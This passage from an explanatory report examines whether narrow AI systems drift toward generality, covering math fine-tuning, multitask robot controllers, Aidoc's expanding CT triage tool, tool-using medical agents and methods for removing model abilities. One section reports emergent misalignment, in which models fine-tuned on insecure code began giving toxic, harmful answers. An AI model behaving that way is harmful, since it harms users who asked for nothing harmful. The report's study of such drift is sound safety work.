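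The researchers admit that the puzzle is contrived, and even here the networks needed varied tasks only from within their own field, because the easy tasks were parts of the hard one. A developer who knew which simpler skills make up mammogram reading could teach those first and still end up with a system that only reads mammograms.

Developers rarely know what the simpler skills are. Training on everything includes them without anyone having to identify them, which may be one reason general models do so well at particular jobs. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, assume that advanced skills require simpler ones, but they don't test this. Michaud and colleagues leave open how a general model's abilities fit together. If it has learned many separate mechanisms, one for each kind of task, a narrow system could work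 with only a few of them. If its abilities all come from a single algorithm, narrow systems of the same strength may be hard to build.

### Superhuman skill in one field

AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, show that a system can excel at its task without broad abilities. They didn't need training in unrelated fields such as law or cookery, and they gained no ability in those fields as they improved.

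This is what one would expect from their training. Playing itself a million more times gives a Go program only more Go to learn from. It can also output only moves on a board, so it couldn't answer a legal question even if its parameters held the answer. Scientists have adapted AlphaFold to more uses, but they all concern biological molecules.

These examples don't settle what happens in a system with less restricted outputs. A language model can attempt almost any task in words, so training it on one subject can affect the others in many more ways.

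### What mathematics training does to a language model

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of a general language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions that a larger model had written, after removing those with wrong answers. They trained the other with reinforcement learning, so it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

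The table gives average scores out of 100, with four tests in each group.

| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

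(The paper gives 60.0 instead of 51.0 in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, imitation cut scores by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised them. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 69.2 before training, 42.3 after imitation and 70.0 after reinforcement learning.

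The gains in other reasoning were uneven across tests. On one planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7 to above 65 with either method. Without that test, the average is 37.5 after imitation, barely above the starting 36.6, and 46.2 after reinforcement learning. Imitation improved the science score but lowered the programming score. Some of the rise in planning may come from the model learning to format its answers as the test requires.

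Huan and colleagues also measured how far each method changed the probabilities the model gave to different words. Reinforcement learning changed them much less than imitation did. In mathematical answers, it mostly affected words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. This fits how the methods work, since reinforcement learning strengthens some of the solutions a model already produces, while imitation makes it write more like another model.

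The researchers found a similar difference between the methods when they tested more than 20 published models, although those models also differed in other ways. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

So training in one subject can improve a language model's work in others, but Qwen3-14B-Base was already general before the experiment, so this isn't a case of a narrow system becoming general. Mathematics training may have improved habits that are useful in many subjects, such as working in steps and checking the result. The model could apply them to chemistry because it had already learned some chemistry, which a network trained only on equations would not have done.

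### When bad behaviour spreads

Fine-tuning a model in one field can also change how it behaves in others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model meant for programming.

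Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material, so the flaws in the code can't explain the change on their own. It seems to matter whether the answers would harm a person who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

Fine-tuning in this experiment changed the models' general conduct rather than their abilities. They could presumably have written hostile text before, and fine-tuning made them do so more often. The result therefore does not support the idea that narrow training creates general intelligence. It still matters to anyone who makes a specialised product by fine-tuning, because a company that tests a coding assistant only on code would miss the change.

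### Robots that learn together

Robotics is a more practical field for testing whether a system needs broad training to excel, because researchers can train one controller on a single task and another on several, then run both on the same robot.

In *ExT*, Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks in simulation to control an excavator at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university. Each network learned up to four tasks: digging, recovering after the bucket hits a buried obstacle, dumping the load, and moving the empty arm. On the real machine, a network trained only to dump missed its target by 8.5 centimetres on average. A network also trained to move the arm missed by 5.0 centimetres, and one trained on all four tasks missed by 3.6. The errors varied a good deal between attempts, so the improvement from two tasks to four may be chance. In simulation without disturbances, the network trained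 on two tasks was slightly more accurate than the one trained on four.

Earlier training also made new skills much easier to learn. A network that already knew how to dig and move the arm learned to dump from 1,000 demonstrations and succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a new network trained on the same demonstrations. The first network still succeeded at digging 98 per cent of the time afterwards, because Zhai and colleagues had mixed in examples of the old tasks.

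The benefit depended on the network's design. The successful networks were transformers, the design behind most large language models. With an older design, training on all four tasks increased the average dumping error in simulation from 3.1 to 21.7 centimetres.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is the most rigorous of these comparisons. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute trained robot arms on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, and compared them with arms trained on one task each. The people judging the real-world trials did not know which controller they were watching.

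Before fine-tuning for a particular task, the broadly trained controllers did no better overall than the single-task controllers, and they did worse in ordinary real-world conditions. After fine-tuning, they did better overall, and in simulation they needed less than 30 per cent of the task's data to match the single-task controllers. Broad training helped most when conditions changed. Among 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the broad training, the fine-tuned controllers were clearly better in three under normal conditions and in ten under altered conditions.

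Walking robots show the same pattern. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one controller shared by 12 humanoid robots earned about 85 per cent of the reward earned by controllers trained separately for each robot. After fine-tuning for each robot, it earned about 10 per cent more than the separate controllers. *Being-H0.5* (2026) also reports that its specialised controllers performed slightly better than its shared one.

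Joint training can also make a system much worse. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for 16 simulated robots, most of them with two or four legs. With recordings of expert walking, the average score was 63.30 when the robots trained separately and 63.35 when they trained together. The researchers then used recordings in which 70 per cent of the movement came from early, clumsy attempts. One four-legged robot scored 13.76 when trained alone and 52.39 when trained with the others, but two humanoids did far worse with joint training, one of them dropping from 78.93 to 0.86.

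Abe and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting adjustments. A change to the shared parameters that helps one robot may hurt another, and few robots in the data were similar enough to the humanoids to produce changes that helped them. Updating the parameters for one group of robots with similar bodies at a time reduced the conflict.

Broad training seems to help most when a robot has little good data of its own. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports results consistent with this for three kinds of robot. Data from the other two helped the humanoid most, because it had the least data, and simply adding such data did much less for the robot that already had plenty. Some robots could also do tasks that only another robot had practised. But it is hard to say exactly what carries over. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) points out that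 a controller may have learned useful movements from other robots, or may just have become less sensitive to how a scene looks.

Material from outside robotics has so far added less. In *UniWAM* (2026), training on robot data first raised the average success rate from 46.23 to 67.53 per cent. Adding questions about pictures to that data left the rate at 67.13 per cent, although such questions helped once the mixture also included recordings of people. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar result for the robot model π0.5. Data from other robots and places was important when the model worked in unfamiliar homes. Web data helped it with objects missing from the robot data, but had no statistically significant effect on its overall success.

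Drexler and Aguirre each seem partly right. Drexler's expectation holds for the excavator, whose network got better at its tasks and still outputs only speeds for the cabin and arm joints. Aguirre's concern applies to the developers, who have good reason to add tasks and machines when they want better performance. A company might train its excavator controller on crane data to make it dig better, and the controller could then also quickly learn to operate a crane. The controller's field would widen because the company chose to broaden its training, and the controller could still be far from able to draft contracts.

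### How the outcome depends on the way a system is built

| How developers build the system | Example | What happens to its range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch, on one task | AlphaGo | It stays within the task |
| From scratch, on several related tasks | The excavator network of Zhai and colleagues | Related tasks can help or harm each other, and the system stays within its field |
| By fine-tuning a general model | The mathematics models of Huan and colleagues | It is general from the start, and its other abilities can rise or fall |
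| By adding documents and instructions to a general model | An assistant that answers doctors' questions | It is general from the start, and the parameters don't change |

A mammogram reader trained only on scans is therefore unlikely to become general by accident, however much it improves. A product made from a general model may keep more or less of that model's original ability, and pruning is one way to reduce what remains.

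### Measuring drift

A developer who wants to know whether a system's abilities are spreading can measure them during training. Drift here means any change in what a system can do outside its field. Suppose a company is fine-tuning a general model to write radiology reports. It could proceed like this:

1. Before training, choose tests in the field and outside it. The outside tests should cover neighbouring subjects, distant ones and any ability that would be dangerous.
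2. Run every test on the original model.
3. Save a copy of the model each time its score on radiology reports rises by ten points.
4. Run all the outside tests on each copy, with the same questions and instructions.

The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Copy | Radiology reports | Chemistry | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| First | 60 | 41 | 44 |
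| Second | 70 | 43 | 39 |
| Third | 80 | 52 | 31 |

Some of these changes could be chance. If a test has *n* questions and the model gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of the difference between two copies is roughly

√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 questions and about half of them answered correctly, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.5 percentage points, so a change of less than about 7 points may be due to chance. The second copy's changes are all within that range. By the third copy, chemistry has risen by 12 points and programming has fallen by 14, so both abilities have probably changed. A company worried about the chemistry could release the second copy and give up ten points on radiology reports. It would not have known about this option if it had tested only the original and final models.

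It is tempting to reduce such results to one number. Huan and colleagues use a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative change outside the field) / (average relative change in the field)

The index is positive if other abilities rose along with the trained one and negative if they fell. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was 29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after imitation. But it uses relative changes, which exaggerate gains from a low starting score. Without one conversation test, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, the 29.3 would be about 5. The index is also divided by the gain in the trained subject, so a small gain there inflates it. The change in points on each test is less likely to mislead.

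A falling score is also ambiguous. A model may do badly at programming because it has lost the skill, or because it now answers every question in the style of a radiology report. The developer can check by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model on programming examples. If the score recovers after far fewer examples than a new model would need, most of the skill was still there.

Tests of ability would also miss the kind of change Betley and colleagues found, so the company should ask each copy ordinary questions from outside radiology and look for harmful answers.

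The developer of a mammogram reader can't give it a chemistry test, but can test the inner part of its network by attaching a simple formula to it, as Google's researchers did to grade photographs of the retina. If the inner part became more useful for finding broken bones or lung disease with each new version, that would be drift, even though the product hospitals use could still report only breast cancer.

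## How products and combined systems widen in scope

A company can keep adding tasks to a product while every model inside it stays within its field. The company can also connect narrow models to a general model that uses them as tools. Tests for drift could miss both kinds of growth because they cover one model at a time.

### From one finding to eleven

Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells software that checks CT scans for emergencies. Radiologists typically read emergency scans in order of arrival, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, so a patient with a torn artery may wait behind 20 people who have nothing seriously wrong. Aidoc's software checks each scan when it arrives and alerts a radiologist if it detects signs of an urgent problem. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage.

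*Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through the FDA, traces how Aidoc's product grew. It began as a tool for a single finding, broken ribs. Aidoc later announced that it had derived this tool from CARE, its own foundation model for medicine.

| FDA clearance | What the tool looks for |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Rib fractures |
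| May 2025 | Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery |
| January 2026 | Eleven findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys |
| February 2026 | Four more, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm |

News reports described the January tool as covering 14 conditions, but the FDA's summary (2026) lists 11. Aidoc (2026) reached 14 by adding three findings it already had clearance for.

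A foundation model makes each addition cheaper. Innolitics explains that a company with an older model for collapsed lungs had to retrain it from scratch to find broken ribs. A foundation model has already learned from a large amount of mostly unlabelled data, so it needs far fewer labelled scans for each new finding. In the earlier cost comparison's terms, Aidoc has already paid *F* and now pays only *a* for each extra task.

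The 11-finding tool covers more findings than the aortic-dissection tool but does the same kind of work, sending an alert with a low-quality preview image. It can't make a diagnosis or move other patients down the queue, and radiologists still read every scan.

### Why buyers and sellers want wider products

A hospital that bought 14 separate tools might have to sign 14 contracts and connect each one to its scan archive. Each tool could show its alerts in a different place, leaving staff to decide which to deal with first. A single product needs one contract and one connection, and puts all its alerts in one reading queue. Aidoc uses this argument in its sales pitch, saying that "disconnected models create disconnected workflows."

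The seller also benefits, because it can offer another finding to a hospital that already has its software without requiring a new installation. A rival's single product has to be good enough to justify a separate installation, which is a problem for the roughly 500 companies with only one device on the FDA's list.

AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures $150M to accelerate clinical-grade CARE* reports that Aidoc plans to move all its models to CARE and to cover 90 per cent of clinically relevant diseases within three years. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company also sees a use for the software outside emergency departments, in clinics where routine scans can wait a long time to be read. Aidoc's competitors are widening their products too. Innolitics describes one device that flags seven urgent findings on abdominal scans and another product that can detect more than 120 findings on chest X-rays.

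### What each extra check costs

False alerts add up within one product just as they do across separate tools. If a product runs 14 checks, each with 98 per cent specificity and independent errors, about 25 per cent of scans that show none of the conditions would trigger at least one alert.

Aidoc's own test results give nearly the same answer. According to the FDA summary, specificity ranged from 95.7 per cent for abscesses to 99.3 per cent for kidney injuries and obstructions of the large bowel. Multiplying the 11 specificities gives 0.76, so about 24 per cent of scans with none of these findings would raise a false alert. Adding the four checks that the FDA cleared in February would raise the figure to 32 per cent.

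Real errors are not independent, because a metal implant, a blurred image or the after-effects of surgery can cause errors in several checks on the same scan, and all the checks share any weaknesses in the foundation model. When false alerts fall on the same scans, fewer patients get one. With the greatest possible overlap, 4.3 per cent of scans would raise a false alert, which is the rate for abscesses alone. With no overlap, the figure would be 26.6 per cent, the sum of the 11 rates. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

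Many of the test's negative cases were people with other inflammations, cancers or injuries. Some of these patients would have needed urgent attention, so an alert with the wrong label could still have helped them. Healthy people's scans might set off fewer false alerts than the test suggests.

However, about half of the test scans for each finding were positive, a far higher share than a hospital would see. If 20 in every 1,000 scans showed appendicitis, the tool would flag about 20 correctly and 22 wrongly.

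Aidoc tested five settings for each check. The table shows three of them, with averages and false-alert rates calculated from the FDA summary.

| Setting | Average sensitivity | Scans with at least one false alert, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most sensitive | 98.5% | 56% |
| Default | 97.1% | 24% |
| Most specific | 92.1% | 3.5% |

Moving from the default to the most specific setting removes most false alerts but raises the average share of missed cases from about 3 per cent to 8 per cent. Each specificity estimate is based on only 126 to 141 negative scans, so the last figure in the table could be wrong by several percentage points.

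False alerts limit how far a product can grow by adding checks of the present quality. With 100 independent checks, each at 98 per cent specificity, 87 per cent of scans would have at least one false alert. To keep that figure at 25 per cent, each check would need a specificity of about 99.7 per cent.

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears AI triage tool that can detect 14 acute conditions* reports that the tool produced far fewer false alarms than older, single-use ones. The FDA summary contains no evidence for this. It compares the measured performance of the new tool and the aortic-dissection tool only on speed, and the new tool was slower, averaging 45 seconds to send an alert compared with 10.7 for the other.

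### General models that call specialised tools

Scope can also widen when a general model operates specialised ones as tools. The developer gives a language model a written description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The language model can then write a request for a tool in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the language model's input. The language model then uses the result in its answer or passes it to another tool.

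Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built an agent for cancer care around GPT-4. It had these tools:

- MedSAM, a model that outlines a tumour on a scan so that software can measure it
- models that predict from a microscope slide whether a tumour has particular genetic changes
- a version of GPT-4 that writes reports on CT and MRI scans
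- a calculator
- searches of Google, the medical index PubMed and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations

After using the tools, the agent searched a library of about 6,800 medical documents and wrote advice with references. For one patient, it had MedSAM outline the tumour on two scans taken at different times, then used the calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, it used a slide to confirm a suspected mutation and looked up the treatment in OncoKB.

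Ferber and colleagues tested the agent on 20 realistic simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. They listed 109 points that a complete set of answers should contain. GPT-4 alone covered 30.3 per cent of them, and the agent covered 87.2 per cent. GPT-4 alone had neither the tools nor the document library, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Much of the gain presumably came from facts that GPT-4 couldn't get by itself, such as the size of a tumour. Four experts judged 245 statements in the agent's answers and found 16 wrong and another six potentially harmful.

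The researchers also replaced GPT-4 with other general models and kept the same tools. GPT-4 completed 87.5 per cent of the 64 tool uses that the cases required, compared with 39.1 per cent for Llama-3 70B and 7.8 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B, two models that anyone can download. Llama sometimes invented tumour locations. Good results on these cases therefore required both a strong general model and the specialised tools, since GPT-4 achieved little without them.

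Ferber and colleagues argue that this design is better than a single very large medical model. A hospital can update the documents without retraining anything, and researchers can test and replace each tool separately. Different organisations can each build a tool from the data they hold, so nobody has to collect all the medical data in one place. Doctors can also see what each tool reported.

But testing each tool separately isn't enough to test the combined system. If MedSAM outlined the wrong area, the calculator would still do its sum correctly but report a false growth rate. If four tools in a chain were each right 95 per cent of the time, their errors were independent and any error spoiled the answer, the chain would be right only 81 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the individual tools in this study also needed more testing. For example, they had no expert-drawn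 outlines to compare with MedSAM's.

### An agent that gives orders

The 2025 agent's tools only return information. In June 2026, Ferber and another group of colleagues published *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* in *Nature*. The paper describes MIRA, an agent whose tools also carry out decisions. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit patients. Its 11 tools offer more than 85,000 options. The researchers gave it more than 500 cases from the records of real emergency patients, and a second AI agent played each patient.

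On 311 of these cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Four experienced specialists scored 78.1 per cent, and a mixed group of specialists and junior doctors scored 71.1 per cent. The doctors normally worked in Germany, whose emergency departments differ from those that produced the records, and the general models inside MIRA may have been trained on the records. Reviewers found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's recommendations, but the researchers report that its care fell short of best practice for a small share of patients.

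The study didn't include a version of MIRA without its tools, so it can't show how much they added. An experiment with Google's medical system AMIE suggests that some additions will stop being useful. AMIE adds a second agent, medical guidelines and special training to a language model. The Decoder reports that these additions helped an older Gemini model a great deal but gave a newer one almost no advantage.

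Additions that guide a model's reasoning are probably the easiest for a better model to replace. A better model would still need a connection to a patient's records and a way to measure a tumour. It might eventually do the measuring itself, though Ferber and colleagues doubt that a general medical model would match specialised ones at predicting rare mutations or measuring changes of a few millimetres.

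This suggests a milder form of displacement, in which specialised models remain as components but doctors interact only with the general model. The general model's supplier could swap one specialised tool for another without its customers noticing.

### Who coordinates

Drexler expected people to combine bounded services, and thought the result would be safer than one all-purpose agent. His critics answer that the combination is itself a general agent, and that every narrow tool makes it more capable. The cancer agent supports the second claim, since its tools let GPT-4 do work it could not do alone. Whether a combination is dangerous depends largely on who sets its goal, who approves its steps and whether the coordinating part is general.

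| System | Who sets the goal | Who approves the steps | Is the coordinating part general? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aidoc's triage tool | Aidoc, before it sells the product | Nobody approves the alerts, but a radiologist reads every scan | No |
| The 2025 cancer agent | The person who asks about a patient | Nobody approves the use of tools; doctors would decide on treatment | Yes, GPT-4 |
| MIRA | The researchers, who ask it to diagnose and treat each patient | Nobody, within the simulation | Yes, GPT-4o and o1-preview |

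Depending on the goal, the same parts can form a bounded service or something much closer to the agent that Aguirre fears. Suppose a car maker connects a general model to an aerodynamic surrogate and a solver. If an engineer asks it to reduce the drag of one body shape within fixed dimensions, the job has a clear end and the engineer can check the result. If the company also connects it to purchasing and email, and asks it to make next year's cars more profitable, the model has to choose its own smaller goals across the whole business.

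Approving each step takes little time when there are few steps. The 20 cancer cases needed 64 uses of a tool, about three per patient, so a doctor could have approved them all. But there is little point in approving a database search. A hospital using an agent like MIRA could let it read test results freely and require a doctor to sign every prescription. This arrangement suits the limited-use view, because the hospital can also withdraw one tool and leave the others connected. Jakob Kather, whose group helped to develop MIRA, compares such systems to an autopilot and says that doctors will always keep ultimate responsibility. Doctors can exercise that responsibility only if they have time to check the orders they sign.

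The coordinating part doesn't have to be general. A hospital could write an ordinary program that runs a fracture detector on every chest scan and sends the positive scans to a second tool, though it could only follow the sequences its programmers wrote. A general coordinator can combine tools in ways nobody planned, which helps with an unusual patient but makes it impossible to test every combination beforehand.

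A strict rule against general models would exclude GPT-4 as a coordinator and lose the improvement it brought to the cancer cases. A rule that only required each tool to be narrow would allow MedSAM, the slide models and the calculator, but would not cover the more capable general system they formed with GPT-4.

Limiting the list of tools may not keep the system's scope fixed for long either. Ferber and colleagues suggest that a future agent could improve inadequate tools or build new ones where they are needed. The agent could then widen its own scope without a company deciding to add anything.

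## Removing unneeded abilities from a general model

Most specialised language products start from a general model, so a developer who wants one that is narrow in ability has to remove abilities. Removing one dangerous topic can make the model safer, but it stays general. To make it narrow, the developer has to keep one field and remove everything else.

Researchers often judge the result by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 per cent gives 2.30. The developer wants the loss to rise on text that involves the unwanted ability and stay low on all other text.

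### Pruning

To prune a network, a developer scores each part by how much the wanted task depends on it, deletes the lowest-scoring parts, and usually trains the rest further on that task.

Michaud and colleagues treated each neuron, together with its connections, as one part. To score a neuron, they switched it off and measured the change in average loss on the chosen field:

score = |loss with the neuron − loss without it|

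Suppose that switching off one neuron raises a model's loss on Python code from 1.20 to 1.21, and switching off another raises it to 1.50. Each neuron's score is the increase in loss, 0.01 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the first is removed before the second. A language model has too many neurons to test one by one, so the researchers estimated the scores. They calculated how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, multiplied that slope by the parameter's value, and added up the results for each neuron. A single calculation of the slopes is enough to score every neuron, but the estimates matched the true scores only moderately well.

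Pruning is a poor way to separate skills if a network spreads each skill over many neurons. Michaud and colleagues saw this in small networks that had learned two separate sets of parity tasks. When they pruned a network as much as they could while preserving its ability at one set, it often kept some ability at the other. How much it kept depended heavily on the random seed used for training.

They then tried a penalty that gathers a skill into fewer neurons. During extra training on the wanted task, the algorithm minimises

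loss + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of all the neurons)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Take two neurons with two parameters each. If one holds the values 3 and 0 and the other holds 4 and 0, their sizes add up to 7. If one neuron holds both the 3 and the 4, its size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the other neuron is empty and can go. After this training, the parity networks needed fewer neurons for the wanted tasks, and the unwanted ones did not survive at any level of pruning.

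### Distillation and the Python experiment

In distillation, the developer gives a small model (the student) and a large one (the teacher) the same text from the field, compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next word, and adjusts the student to reduce the mismatch:

mismatch = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q* is the student's. If the teacher gives two possible words 90 and 10 per cent and the student gives them 50 each, the mismatch is 0.37. It falls to zero when the student agrees with the teacher. The student learns that the second word was possible but unlikely, which it could not learn from a single example of the text.

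The student's abilities outside the field depend on its starting parameters. If these are random and the student is trained only on Python files, it can learn little about subjects that those files don't mention. But Michaud and colleagues cite earlier research in which general training before distillation substantially improved the student. A student trained this way may keep some of its ability outside the field.

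In their language model test, Michaud and colleagues pruned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python. They compared it with models trained from scratch and with models distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python much better than either alternative. The researchers call this finding tentative, and did not tune their training settings for each model size. The comparison also does not count the data Meta used to train the original model, so it applies to a developer who already has a general model.

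Here, plain pruning followed by retraining was more efficient than using the penalty. After a moderate amount of retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring ones. Llama does not seem to have a set of neurons for Python, or at least none that could be found using the scores.

If it hardly matters which neurons are removed, pruning is a convenient way to make a small Python model, but it does not separate Python from the model's other abilities. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a narrow model. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the models may have lost their abilities in chemistry and French or kept much of both.

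### Deleting experts

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which look easier to divide. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A developer can delete the experts that the router rarely chooses for tasks in a given field.

In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) pruned DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in a layer. They ran the model on 25 examples from a field, scored each expert by how much it contributed, and kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer, without any retraining.

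| Experts kept in each layer | Medical exam questions | Average of eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 256 | 92.7 | 67.2 |
| 128, chosen for each field separately | 91.7 | 66.6 |
| 128, chosen for all the fields together | 91.2 | 61.5 |
| 128, chosen at random | 57.7 | 17.4 |

Here the choice of experts mattered a great deal, perhaps because the model wasn't retrained to repair a bad choice. But the version whose experts were chosen for all the fields together kept over 90 per cent of the full model's average score on tests that included mathematics, programming, finance and medicine. A model can therefore lose half its experts and still be general, so the high medical score of the version pruned for medicine doesn't show that it lost its other abilities.

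Dong and colleagues also deleted the experts that were important in one field but not in others. Without the science experts, the model's score on a science test fell from 70.9 to 59.1, while its mathematics score rose by about two points. So some experts do specialise, but the model kept most of its scientific ability, since guessing would score about 25 on that science test.

Developers can also train a model so that its abilities are easier to separate. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. For each training document, the router selected a pool of experts, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool. Because a document usually covers one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or biology without anybody labelling the data. Keeping only a quarter of the experts,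 chosen for one subject, lowered scores on tests of that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for a standard model. Keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3 points, compared with 15 for the standard model.

Wang and colleagues wanted to save memory, and a score on the kept subject is the right measure for that, but judging safety requires scores on the other subjects. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes pruning a model for one field and then testing it on others. Performance in the other fields fell unevenly, and fairly little when the model was pruned for physics or psychology.

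### Unlearning

Unlearning trains an ability out of a model without removing any part of the network. One common method is RMU, described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). It pushes the network's internal signals towards random values on text about the unwanted topic and keeps them as they were on text about other subjects. Another method trains the model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible over the candidates for the next word when it reads text on the unwanted topic.

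Unlearning costs much less than building a new model, but it may leave most of the original knowledge in the model, unused. Further training can sometimes restore removed abilities, and this is generally easier after unlearning than after filtering the training data.

Developers can also train a model to refuse every request outside its field. Yunis, Huo and colleagues call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), and found that it can work across three families of language models. A coding assistant trained this way keeps its other abilities but refuses to use them, like the doctors' assistant that declines to write a limerick.

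### Filtering the training data

Filtering keeps unwanted material out of the training data, so the model never learns from it. The developer must do this before training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge related to biological threats, and measured it with questions about less dangerous knowledge from the same area. Their filter worked in three steps:

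1. A language model drew up a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on the topic.
2. Software searched all the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents had too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those that were really about the topic.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the search had picked out. This removed 8.42 per cent of the main training data and 9.36 per cent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

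Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than an unfiltered model, though a method applied after training lowered the score further.

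The researchers observed no loss of unrelated ability when they tested everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the target area. This is good evidence for models of that size, but the models tested were weaker than other public models of similar size, and a stronger model might have more ability to lose.

The filtered models could still use information on the topic when it appeared in their input. In specialised products that use retrieval, a document collection can therefore supply knowledge that the developer left out of training.

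Rathi and Radford tried to remove a whole field, medicine, while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, so an article about growing vegetables could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest. On two sets of medical exam questions, their largest filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

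They also measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model, it was less than a seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used with token filtering, and about a thirtieth with document filtering. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models, although leading models are far larger than any tested.

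Filtering training data can also limit systems that are already specialised. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of the biological model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Removing a topic may therefore reduce the danger that a narrow biology tool poses within its own field.

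### Steering knowledge into removable parts

Filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the target documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets, and the rest were harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful biology but miss more of the target documents.

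Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling where a network stores what it learns, so that developers can delete that part later. Shilov and colleagues improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that learned from English Wikipedia. It works like this:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted field. For biology, this included 64 of 4,096 neurons.
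2. When the model reads text labelled as biology, adjust only the reserved part.
3. When it reads text labelled as something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, train the whole network normally.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

At any given level of general performance, this method removed more of the model's knowledge of biology than filtering did. It weakened the model about as much as a 5 per cent cut in training computation would.

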